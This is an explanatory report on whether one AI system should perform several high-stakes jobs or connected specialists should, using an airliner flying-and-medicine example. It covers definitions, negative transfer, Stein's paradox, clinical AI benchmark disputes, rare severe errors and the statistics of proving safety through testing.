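# One AI for several high-stakes jobs, or connected specialists

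## What it means for one AI to do several high-stakes jobs

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one kind of work, such as playing chess, while others do many. A chatbot can draft a contract, repair a computer program and comment on a photograph of a rash. People can tolerate uneven skill across such tasks when mistakes do little harm. Uneven skill is harder to accept in high-stakes jobs, meaning work in which a single error can kill, injure or cause large irreversible loss, such as flying an aircraft, prescribing drugs or running a nuclear reactor. Engineers, regulators and companies have to decide whether one AI should do several of these jobs.

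Suppose two of these jobs arise on one flight. An AI is flying an airliner across an ocean, with cabin crew aboard but no pilot or doctor. Two hours from the nearest airport, a passenger develops chest pain. Someone or something has to work out how ill he is, tell the crew what to give him, and decide whether to turn back.

The airline could have prepared for this in three ways. It could have bought one system that both flies the aircraft and treats the passenger. A system responsible for two or more high-stakes jobs is called a combined system. The airline could instead have put separate flying and medical systems aboard, each on its own computer. Or it could have bought a flying system with no medical skill and a data link to a medical system on the ground. The aircraft would then send down the passenger's symptoms and pulse and relay the advice that comes back. The engineer Eric Drexler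 has proposed this arrangement on a far larger scale, with many bounded AI services in place of one general system.

All three look the same to the passenger, because in each case a flight attendant describes his symptoms to a screen and an answer appears. But the question of whether "a single AI" flew the plane and treated him could mean any of four things, and the answer may differ for each.

### Four senses of "a single AI"

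The confusion comes from the difference between a model and a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines a model as a program that takes inputs and predicts, classifies or generates something from them. A system combines one or more models with the other parts needed for practical use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and software that processes content.

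Usage elsewhere is looser. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from academic papers, regulators and standards bodies. They counted 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model", and found that official documents are often vague about the boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model is the architecture plus the trained parameters, the numbers that the network learned. Anything added to it, starting with the interface that carries inputs and outputs, is part of the system.

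Developers make a model in stages. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, produces a base model with broad knowledge, and later training refines it for particular work. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Many products can therefore share one base model, though they may differ in their tuning, tools, permissions and safeguards.

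This gives the first sense of "a single AI", which is the same base model. Suppose the airline chose separate systems from two makers. Both makers may have licensed the same base model, then one tuned it on flight data and the other on clinical records. The two systems would then share habits learned by the base model. Conversely, a combined system may contain several models, so it could use one to fly and an unrelated one to treat patients.

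A running instance is one copy of a model at work, with its own inputs and its own working memory. A computer can load the same trained parameters twice and run two instances that exchange no data. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites AutoGPT, an early program for letting language models pursue goals step by step, and OpenAI's o1 as systems that use several models, or several instances of one model, together. So even inside the combined system, the designers can either give the passenger his own instance or feed his pulse and the aircraft's altitude into the same one.

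In the third sense, one AI means one approved product. Regulators approve a product for an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions that its maker claims. In August 2026 the US medical regulator, the FDA (2026), issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some about "device master files" for foundation models, the FDA's term for what this report calls base models. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device's maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. Two devices built on the same base model are therefore still separate products. The model within a single product may also change, because a supplier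 may update its AI after the device has gone on sale, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

Finally, the operator is whoever runs the system day to day and is responsible for how it runs. The airline operates everything aboard. A medical company might well operate the system on the ground, with its own staff, maintenance schedule and insurer.

The table gives one plausible set of answers for the invented airliner. These answers apply if the combined system uses one instance of one model, and if both makers in the other two arrangements used the same supplier.

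| Arrangement | Same base model? | Same running instance? | Same approved product? | Same operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system flies and treats | Yes | Yes | Yes, approved for two uses | Yes |
| Two separate systems aboard | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Flying system linked to a medical system on the ground | Yes | No | No | No |

An engineer who worries about flaws in the base model would see one AI in every row, while a regulator would see one AI only in the first row. Neither is mistaken, but they mean different things by "one AI" and could argue for some time about whether it should do both jobs before noticing this.

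Courts and regulators have already dealt with problems in products built on a base model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had built around the model had drawn out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training, and service resumed once OpenAI had added disclosures for users. The disclosures changed the system, but the data may have stayed inside the model. Likewise, on the airliner, a repair to the medical product could leave unchanged the base model that the flying product also uses.

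### Counting what a system can do

Breadth also needs a measure, but the number of purposes a system serves depends on how those purposes are described. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social network. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or predicting the next word. The first description makes the model look very general and the last makes it look very narrow, though the software is the same. They also mention a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied generality to revenue, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. By that standard, they write, BlackRock's trading system Aladdin would probably count as more general than a language model.

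One definition of generality counts the tasks that external users can ask a system to perform, regardless of what happens inside it. A large company that sells one service is specialised on this definition, even though it does its own accounting, hiring and sales. A specialist AI system is therefore one that outsiders can ask to do only one job or a few closely related tasks, while a generalist system is one they can ask to do many unrelated tasks.

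This differs from definitions based on a system's ancestry. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the 2026 survey, counted a system as general-purpose if it was based on a general-purpose model, or even on a specialised model derived from one. The interim report would therefore class a medical device built from a chatbot's base model as general-purpose even if it now only calculates doses, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call it specialised. Both the device's ancestry and its narrow use are worth knowing, but the four senses already cover ancestry under "same base model", so generality can refer only to what outsiders may request.

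El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that their definition is not fully rigorous, and two gaps matter for the airliner. They propose counting the functions that a system's programming interface offers, but a chat window has in effect one function, "reply to this message", through which a user can ask for almost anything. The count therefore has to be of the different requests a user can make. The second gap concerns connections between systems. If the flying system relays medical questions to the ground, the crew can ask the same screen for a new route or a diagnosis, as they could with the combined system. Counted at the screen, the two are equally general. The difference is that the combined system has to get the diagnosis right itself, while the linked one has to relay the question and the reply accurately, which is a much smaller task.

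Flying and medicine are more than two jobs, because medicine alone includes many. The FDA's paper considers functions ranging from giving a patient a health risk score to prescribing medication or starting a set of clinical orders without a human decision, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The paper would sort these functions by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. A single device may perform several sub-tasks and accept open-ended questions, which makes it hard to tell where its intended use stops.

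The passenger with chest pain needs perhaps half a dozen of these functions within ten minutes. The system must ask him the right questions, read a heart monitor, judge how urgent his condition is, check a drug against his allergies and set a dose. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at another. A system could interpret heart tracings superbly and still get the dose wrong. The decision to divert the plane doesn't fit cleanly under either medicine or flying, because it depends on how long the man can wait as well as on fuel, weather and runway length.

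More detailed lists do not fully solve this problem. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount, studies of work have repeatedly found that people do more on the job than the written task describes. A workable rule is to treat two pieces of work as separate jobs when good performance at one would not convince a careful examiner of competence at the other. By that rule, flying aircraft and treating patients are plainly separate jobs, and "medicine" covers several.

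### How things stand in late 2026

The same base models now serve very different fields. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models have cyber capabilities comparable to those the company had recently restricted to vetted security teams. It also reports OpenAI's claim that one of these models, GPT-6.2 Astra, beats an Anthropic rival on legal tasks and leads on financial work. In programming, business demand for Anthropic's Claude Code was so heavy in the spring that the company suffered frequent outages, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*. Medicine draws on the same suppliers. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many devices with generative AI are built on other companies' base models, and that the device makers may know little about those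 models' training data.

Approval has not broadened to match, at least for medical devices in the United States. The FDA expects to keep judging products with generative AI by their intended use and technological characteristics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In 2026 the agency gave two such products "breakthrough" status, which eases development and review but does not permit sale. Both draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiply.

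Cybersecurity is the exception. In June 2026 the US government set up a nominally voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced AI for national security risks before release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in the same month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a government directive. These restrictions applied to whole models regardless of intended use, so a hospital that hoped to use one for discharge letters would also have had to wait.

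Proposals for dividing up high-stakes work fall into three broad groups. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would build specialised systems that each offer outsiders a small, well-specified set of services. Others would make one broadly capable system responsible for several jobs. A third group would have developers build one broad base model and then use tuning, permissions and safeguards to narrow it into products that each do one job. On the airliner, this third approach could put the same base model in the cockpit and in the medical cabinet, but the flight computer still would not help the crew with a question about chest pain.

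## Whether learning many jobs makes a system better or worse at each

A model trained to fly aircraft and treat patients could be better or worse at flying than one trained only to fly. Machine learning researchers have a fair idea of what causes each result.

Joint training helps when jobs share structure. A weather report and a set of medical notes may both be in English, so a model that has learned to read one has already learned much of what it needs to read the other. Researchers call this transfer, and it helps most when a job has little data of its own. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation platform, which can predict one user's tastes much better if it also learns from similar users.

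Joint training hurts performance when the jobs require conflicting changes to the model, a problem researchers call negative transfer. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on that batch. If the flying examples push a parameter up and the medical examples push it down, it may settle at a value that suits neither job. The jobs also share a finite number of parameters, so learning one can leave less capacity for the others.

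A small example with invented numbers shows both effects. A system has to learn how much a drug lowers the pulse on average in adults and how much in children, and each of these counts here as a separate job. It has measurements from 100 adults and 4 children, each with a random error of variance 1. If the system averages each group separately, the expected squared error is 1/100 for adults and 1/4 for children. It could instead pool all 104 measurements and use one average for everybody.

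| Method | Expected squared error, adults | Expected squared error, children |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| One pooled average, if the true amounts are equal | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| One pooled average, if the true amounts differ by 1 | 0.011 | 0.934 |

Pooling hardly matters for the adults, but for the children it either removes nearly all the error or makes it almost four times as large. It helps the children only if the true difference is less than about 0.5, and four children are too few to show reliably whether it is. The designers would have to rely on what they already know about children and the drug.

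With enough parameters, a neural network can store both what two jobs share and what sets them apart, rather than settling for one average. In a fairly clean test of this in 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration, a group of robotics laboratories, trained one control model on data from many kinds of robot arm. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, the shared model generally did better than the method that laboratory had developed for its arm. Where a laboratory had plenty, the shared model did no better than a model of the same design trained on that laboratory's data alone, apparently because it was too small to absorb all the data. A far larger shared model made up most or all of the shortfall.

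On the airliner, data is scarce for the medical job because few passengers fall ill in the air. Records of heart patients on the ground would help the system treat the man with chest pain far more than any amount of flight data. This supports giving the medical system broad medical training, but gives little reason to teach it to fly. The skills both jobs need, such as understanding English, come largely from the base model, and two separate products can use the same base model.

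### Goldfeder and colleagues on specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes a broad case for specialists. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of its four authors.

They argue that humans look general to one another only because humans can't see their own blind spots. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player in history, yet a chess program that can beat him is not especially hard to write. They also expect the best AI systems to be well fitted to particular tasks, as evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival. If a system spreads a finite supply of energy over an infinite number of tasks, the share for each task falls towards zero.

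Their main example is AlphaFold, which was designed and trained for one scientific task, predicting the shapes of proteins. It set a new standard of accuracy, and they doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would match it. For medicine and other high-stakes work, they would build the strongest specialists available and connect them where necessary.

Goldfeder and colleagues rely heavily on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarize as meaning that no single general-purpose method "works best for every problem". In a hypothetical case, three yes-or-no symptoms give eight possible kinds of patient. A system has learned whether seven of these kinds need a certain drug and has to predict the answer for the eighth. If every possible rule connecting symptoms to the drug were equally likely, half of the rules that fit the first seven kinds would prescribe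 the drug to the eighth, so no learning method could beat a coin toss.

But a specialist system that had studied only this drug would also do no better than a coin toss. To do better, it has to assume something about patients, for example that people with similar symptoms usually need similar treatment. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that better performance requires assumptions about the kind of problem. Many of the useful assumptions hold across a great many jobs, however, which weakens their argument. For example, small changes in a reading usually call for small changes in response, whether the reading is a pulse or an airspeed. The theorem therefore rules out a system that excels at every conceivable problem, but we can't use it to determine whether one system can excel at two real jobs.

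The argument from energy has the same weakness. An airline wants a system for two jobs, or perhaps twenty, and even with twenty, each job's share of the budget does not fall to zero. A developer can also enlarge the budget, and some of it will serve several jobs at once.

In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) express the trade-off as a conjecture, R × C ≤ f(B), where R is reliability within a field, C is the number of fields covered and f(B) is a limit that rises with the computing budget B. At the limit, a system that covered twice as many fields with the same budget would be half as reliable in each. They have no proof of this, but they offer a related proposition that a narrow model beats a broad one of the same size, by a margin that grows as the narrow model's field shrinks relative to the whole. The proposition assumes that the fields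 are largely independent, which is what the two sides disagree about. Comparing models of the same size also favors the specialist, because general models are usually much larger.

Most of these authors work for the company Aia Context. Their demonstration model has 37.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and handles one kind of engineering calculation about how beams bend. They report near-perfect scores in that field, but the scores measure how well the model predicts and structures its output, not how it compares with a large general model on the same beams.

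Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument in negative transfer, which does happen. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure. They also concede that the protein and laundry machine might match the specialist if it recovered specialisation internally. Some large models already do roughly this, using different subsets of their parameters for different inputs.

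This concession matters for the airliner because a product with separate flying and medical parts is still a generalist if we define one by what outsiders can ask it to do. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore give a good reason to keep some of the machinery separate, but a much weaker reason to sell it as separate products. AlphaFold doesn't settle this either. It shows what a team can achieve by aiming at one target, but not whether the same network would have done better or worse if it had also had to learn something else.

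### Stein's paradox

A result from statistics appears to favour the generalist. In the 1950s Charles Stein showed that anyone who estimates three or more quantities can reduce the total error by estimating them together, even if they are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialists, call the argument "very compelling" and suggest it may partly explain why models improve when they learn from varied data.

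Suppose an engineer measures p different quantities once each. The measurements are independent, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. If she takes every measurement at face value, the expected squared error is 1 for each quantity and p in total. The James–Stein estimator, which Stein published with Willard James in 1961, multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

1 − (p − 2)/S

Here S is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. The factor usually pulls the estimates towards zero, strongly when the measurements are small and only slightly when they are large. The total expected error becomes

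p − (p − 2)² × (the average value of 1/S)

and this is less than p for any set of true values, provided there are at least three quantities. If all the true values are zero, the average value of 1/S is 1/(p − 2), so the total is p − (p − 2), which equals 2. For ten quantities the joint method therefore has a total error of 2, against 10 for the separate method.

Now suppose one of the ten quantities is unusual, with a true value of about 3.16 (10 when squared), while the other nine are still zero. S now averages 20, with 10 coming from the errors and 10 from the unusual quantity, so the formula gives a factor of 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. The estimate of the unusual quantity then averages about 1.9, which misses by 1.26, or 1.6 when squared. The random error that remains after shrinking adds 0.36, so the estimate's expected squared error is roughly 2, compared with 1 if the engineer had used the raw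 measurement. This approximation treats the factor as fixed. An exact calculation, in which the factor varies with the measurements, gives about 2.9.

The other nine quantities have an error of about 0.37 each, and the total of about 6.2 is still far below 10. Stein's guarantee has held, even though the error in one estimate has almost tripled.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state the guarantee more strongly, describing a general estimator with lower error than the specialised one for each subset of the data. The theorem covers only the total error, and the unusual quantity is a counterexample to their version because its own estimate got worse.

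A lower total error is useful when errors can offset one another. A shop that forecasts the sales of ten products may not care which forecasts improve. But better estimates of wind, fuel and cabin temperature do not help the sick passenger if his dose is wrong. The method also does the most harm to the estimate of the quantity that differs from the rest, and in medicine an unusual patient is often the one who most needs careful attention.

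El-Mhamdi and colleagues add two objections. The theorem ignores how much computing is needed, and it assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. But someone who corrupts one part of a shared collection can damage every estimate drawn from it.

### Generalists and specialists on the same questions

Theory can't predict which effect will be larger for a given pair of jobs, so the evidence has to come from tests. The early tests used models that are now obsolete. In 2023 Bloomberg trained its own model, BloombergGPT, on a mixture of financial and general text. The same year, Microsoft researchers published a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt. Using these techniques, the general model GPT-4 outscored models tuned for medicine on medical exam questions. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) lists Medprompt as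 an early "specialized generalist", its term for AI that outperforms 90% of human experts in at least one field while keeping broad abilities.

In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, published a larger comparison in *Nature Medicine*. They tested two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. The first part used 500 exam-style questions from the MedQA collection, and the second used 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers by their agreement with expert clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results.

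| System | Type | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on both parts, although Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA was three questions in 500. In a third part, twelve clinicians judged answers to 100 real queries from physicians without knowing which system had written them. They rated the general models higher, and rated the clinical tools about the same as the AI summary that appears above Google's search results.

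The companies objected to the study at once, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute. UpToDate complained that the study had a limited sample and that nobody could reproduce it. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. The study's peer reviewers had already pointed out that general models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers during training, which is why the researchers added the real queries. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought these queries were the most convincing part of the study, but Ghassemi added that general models write more fluently and that doctors may favor them for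 it.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They selected 620 of the questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, and asked 149 practising doctors to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. The general models were newer than those in the *Nature Medicine* study, apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appeared in both.

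On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, the lowest scorer, OpenEvidence won 45% of the time, lost about 15% and tied the rest. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily a doctor could check the answer.

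Here too, the winner, OpenEvidence, had a stake in the result. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors, though none of the researchers works for the company and they chose their statistical analysis in advance. Only 1.8% of the 12,000 doctors sent the survey responded. Doctors may also bring OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well. When Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions instead, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

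In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the other direction. They wrote 20 fictitious patient cases and asked for a treatment plan for each from ChatGPT-5 Thinking and two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, the second of which is certified in the European Union as a medical device. Seven breast cancer specialists from different German university hospitals ranked the answers blind and put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 on every criterion, including safety, while the clinical tools averaged between 2.3 and 2.9.

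Answer length may explain some of this disagreement. ChatGPT's plans for the breast cancer patients averaged 927 words, against 322 for OpenEvidence. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 came last, and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. They found that every system was rated more accurate when its answer was the longer of the two, although they report that OpenEvidence still led after they checked for this. Freudenberg and colleagues also removed all citations so that the specialists couldn't tell which system wrote each answer, but this took away a feature that clinical tools are designed to provide.

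The choice of judge also affects the results. Feng and colleagues gave the same comparisons to AI judges, and GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its rankings tended to run against the doctors'. The judges usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a panel of three AI models marked the benchmark answers, so the part that clinicians judged deserves more weight.

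None of these tests isolates the effect of learning many jobs. The makers of the clinical tools do not disclose which base models they use or how they trained them, so OpenEvidence may well have a general model inside it. Freudenberg and colleagues describe OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed as language models that look up relevant documents and then answer from them. Feng and colleagues conclude only that careful engineering for one group of users can produce a better tool. We can infer little from this about whether learning to program makes a model worse at medicine.

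*From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the models came from different companies and differ in much besides their medical training, but it does show that concentrating on one field can make up for smaller size. Exam results may not carry over to the ward, however. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in daily practice.

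The clearest reported advantage for a specialist model comes from financial regulation. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, published by Cambridge's business school, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compared a small model trained on legal and regulatory text with several large general models on classifying regulatory documents. On anti-money-laundering rules, the specialist beat the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. On the newer subject of cryptocurrency, it led the general models by 21 points, a relative gain of 72%.

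The researchers were testing a model they describe as their own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. The percentages also don't show how hard the task was. If 16 points is a gain of 38%, Gemini scored about 42 and the specialist about 58, so even the specialist fell far short of a perfect score.

Another result from the same project favours breadth. The researchers trained another model on several classification schemes at once, and it scored 0.38 on schemes it had never seen, against 0.31 for Mistral 3 Instruct, a general model without that training. Learning several related jobs had helped with a new one, but the jobs were all forms of document classification and resembled each other far more than flying resembles medicine.

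Some of the doctors Spichak interviewed use both specialized and general systems. Rodman looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. By his account, no single system is best for all of even one doctor's questions. Some people predict that general models will absorb every specialist's advantage, so these models may yet catch up on lookups.

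### Average scores and severe errors

The tests above mostly measure how many answers are right or which answers doctors prefer. An airline would instead want to know how often the system makes a mistake that could kill someone.

A system can answer more questions correctly than another and still give more dangerous answers. Suppose one medical system gets 97% of questions right, but one in 1,000 of its answers is potentially fatal. Another gets 94% right, and one in 10,000 of its answers is potentially fatal. On a 500-question test, the first would make about 15 mistakes and the second about 30, so the first would look clearly better. It would also have a 61% chance of finishing the test without a potentially fatal answer. Over 100,000 patients, though, it would give about 100 such answers, and the second would give about 10.

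A success rate also counts all failures equally, so a harmless formatting error weighs as much as a deleted file, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The paper proposes twelve measures of reliability that are independent of accuracy. They cover whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes, whether its confidence is justified, and how severe its failures are. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, reliability had improved noticeably less than capability.

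Narrow systems may have an advantage in consistency. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop report that leading general models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as their specialist did. The medical comparisons can't confirm this, because Freudenberg and colleagues asked each system about each patient only once, and Feng and colleagues set the general models to vary as little as possible. Consistency alone would not be enough, since a system can give the same fatal dose every time.

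*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark for detecting harmful medical advice and argues that reviewing a sample of a system's answers can't reliably detect the rare, severe failures that matter most. The benchmark uses cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists, and medical experts annotated the possible recommendations. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and 4 clinical tools. Their recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. This was the worst result, and the consultations were probably harder than everyday questions, but the rate is far higher than exam scores above 90% would suggest.

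Potential harm may not lead to injury, and evidence about actual patients is missing for both kinds of system. Ghassemi told Spichak there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes.

More than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM results were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. A doctor who compares two answers side by side can easily miss something that both leave out. If neither of two medical systems asks the passenger whether he takes a blood thinner, the doctor may reasonably rate them as equal.

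## Proving a system safe for each job and getting it approved

A good test score shows an airline how a system handled past questions. The airline and its regulator also need a reason to believe that the system will be safe on future flights. Engineers set out that reason in a safety case. As *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains, this is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for one stated purpose and in one stated setting.

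The main claim in a safety case for the airliner's medical system might be that when trained cabin crew use it for an adult with chest pain, with a working heart monitor aboard, fewer than one case in 10,000 will end in advice that could kill or severely injure the patient. These conditions describe the system's operating domain, the range within which its maker has shown that it works. That domain excludes children and flights with a broken monitor.

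The maker then splits the claim into three smaller ones: that it has found every serious way the advice could go wrong, that the system avoids each of them, and that crews carry out the advice as the designers expect. Each needs its own evidence, such as test results, design reviews or trials with real crews. A reviewer might object that all the test patients were on the ground, but the thinner air in a cabin lowers the oxygen in a patient's blood. The maker has to refute the objection or get someone to accept the remaining risk.

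Much of the work comes before any test of the finished system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers do this work for aircraft flight control. They start with the aircraft and its surroundings, including the weather, the crew and the ways sensors fail. They write down what the system must do, look for circumstances in which it could cause harm, set limits to prevent that harm, and check that the limits cover every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work and verify that the finished product matches. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in this last verification. The failures came earlier, from requirements that missed a hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

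A combined system needs this early work twice, because hazards depend on the setting, and flying and medicine are different settings. A list of the ways an aircraft can stall doesn't help identify the ways a heart drug can kill. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the main protection may be a way to disable the robot before they start work.

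Engineers can try to analyse a component before they know where it will be used, and a standard for car electronics allows for this. One of McDermid's team advised on such an analysis for an electric car motor. It was harder than analysing one actual design because it had to cover every possible layout, such as a motor at each wheel or only at the back. A base model has far more possible uses than a motor.

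McDermid and colleagues suggest dividing the safety case for an AI into separate modules for the general-purpose model, the model trained for a particular purpose, and the whole system around it. A combined system could reuse the first module for each of its jobs, but little else. Separate products could also share that module if their makers license the same general-purpose model.

### How many trials a claim needs

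If a system fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a run became implausible. At the usual 95% confidence level, they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3/n is the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

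Aviation engineers commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night some 340 years. A medical target of one dangerous answer in 10,000 cases would require 30,000 test cases without one. A large hospital group could assemble that many, but a single dangerous answer would raise the requirement to about 47,000. If the maker then changed the system to correct the fault, the count would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

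In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

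Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how quickly a program improves. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They found better prospects for systems that act rarely. A flight control system may handle ten inputs a second, while a medical system on an airliner might handle a few cases a week. Fewer inputs per year mean fewer chances to fail, so the allowed failure rate per input can be higher. However, someone has to decide whether each answer was right. If two doctors spend 15 minutes each on each of the 30,000 cases, the marking alone takes 15,000 hours, which is expensive but something a company could do.

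Lower targets can still be demanding. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers software that must average 100,000 hours between failures, the lowest level for critical hardware in one industrial standard. To be 99% confident of this, engineers need nearly 500,000 hours without a failure.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand simulated flights through the same storm provide little more evidence than one, and 30,000 patients from a single hospital may share habits and treatments that people elsewhere do not. When testers overlook these similarities, their bound is too low.

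Evidence from one job also can't fill a gap in the evidence for another. Suppose a combined system completes 29,900 landings and treats 100 patients without a serious error. The 100 patients support only a bound of about 3% on the rate of dangerous medical advice, and a million more landings wouldn't lower it. Testers who pooled the results as 30,000 trials could report a failure rate below one in 10,000, which would hide how weak the medical evidence is.

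The same difficulty arises within medicine. In *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) proposed models that could interpret many kinds of medical data and take on new tasks described in ordinary language. They acknowledged that these models would be unusually hard to validate, because a doctor could ask for something nobody had tested. They suggested that the interface should warn users when a request falls outside the approved uses.

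If a medical system had 40 approved tasks, each with a target of one dangerous error in 10,000, its maker would need 30,000 test cases per task, or 1.2 million in total. The maker could instead draw 30,000 cases at random from everyday use and bound the average error rate across all the tasks. But a task that makes up 1% of everyday use would contribute only about 300 cases, which could rule out an error rate above 1% but not a lower one. If users can ask for anything, the maker has no complete list of tasks to test.

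### Why conventional software gets approved anyway

No airliner has flown 3 billion hours before its approval. Regulators accept flight software because they also have evidence about how engineers designed, wrote and checked it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, develops a cautious way to combine such prior knowledge with test results. It finds that this can reduce the testing needed, although some targets remain too high to verify in practice.

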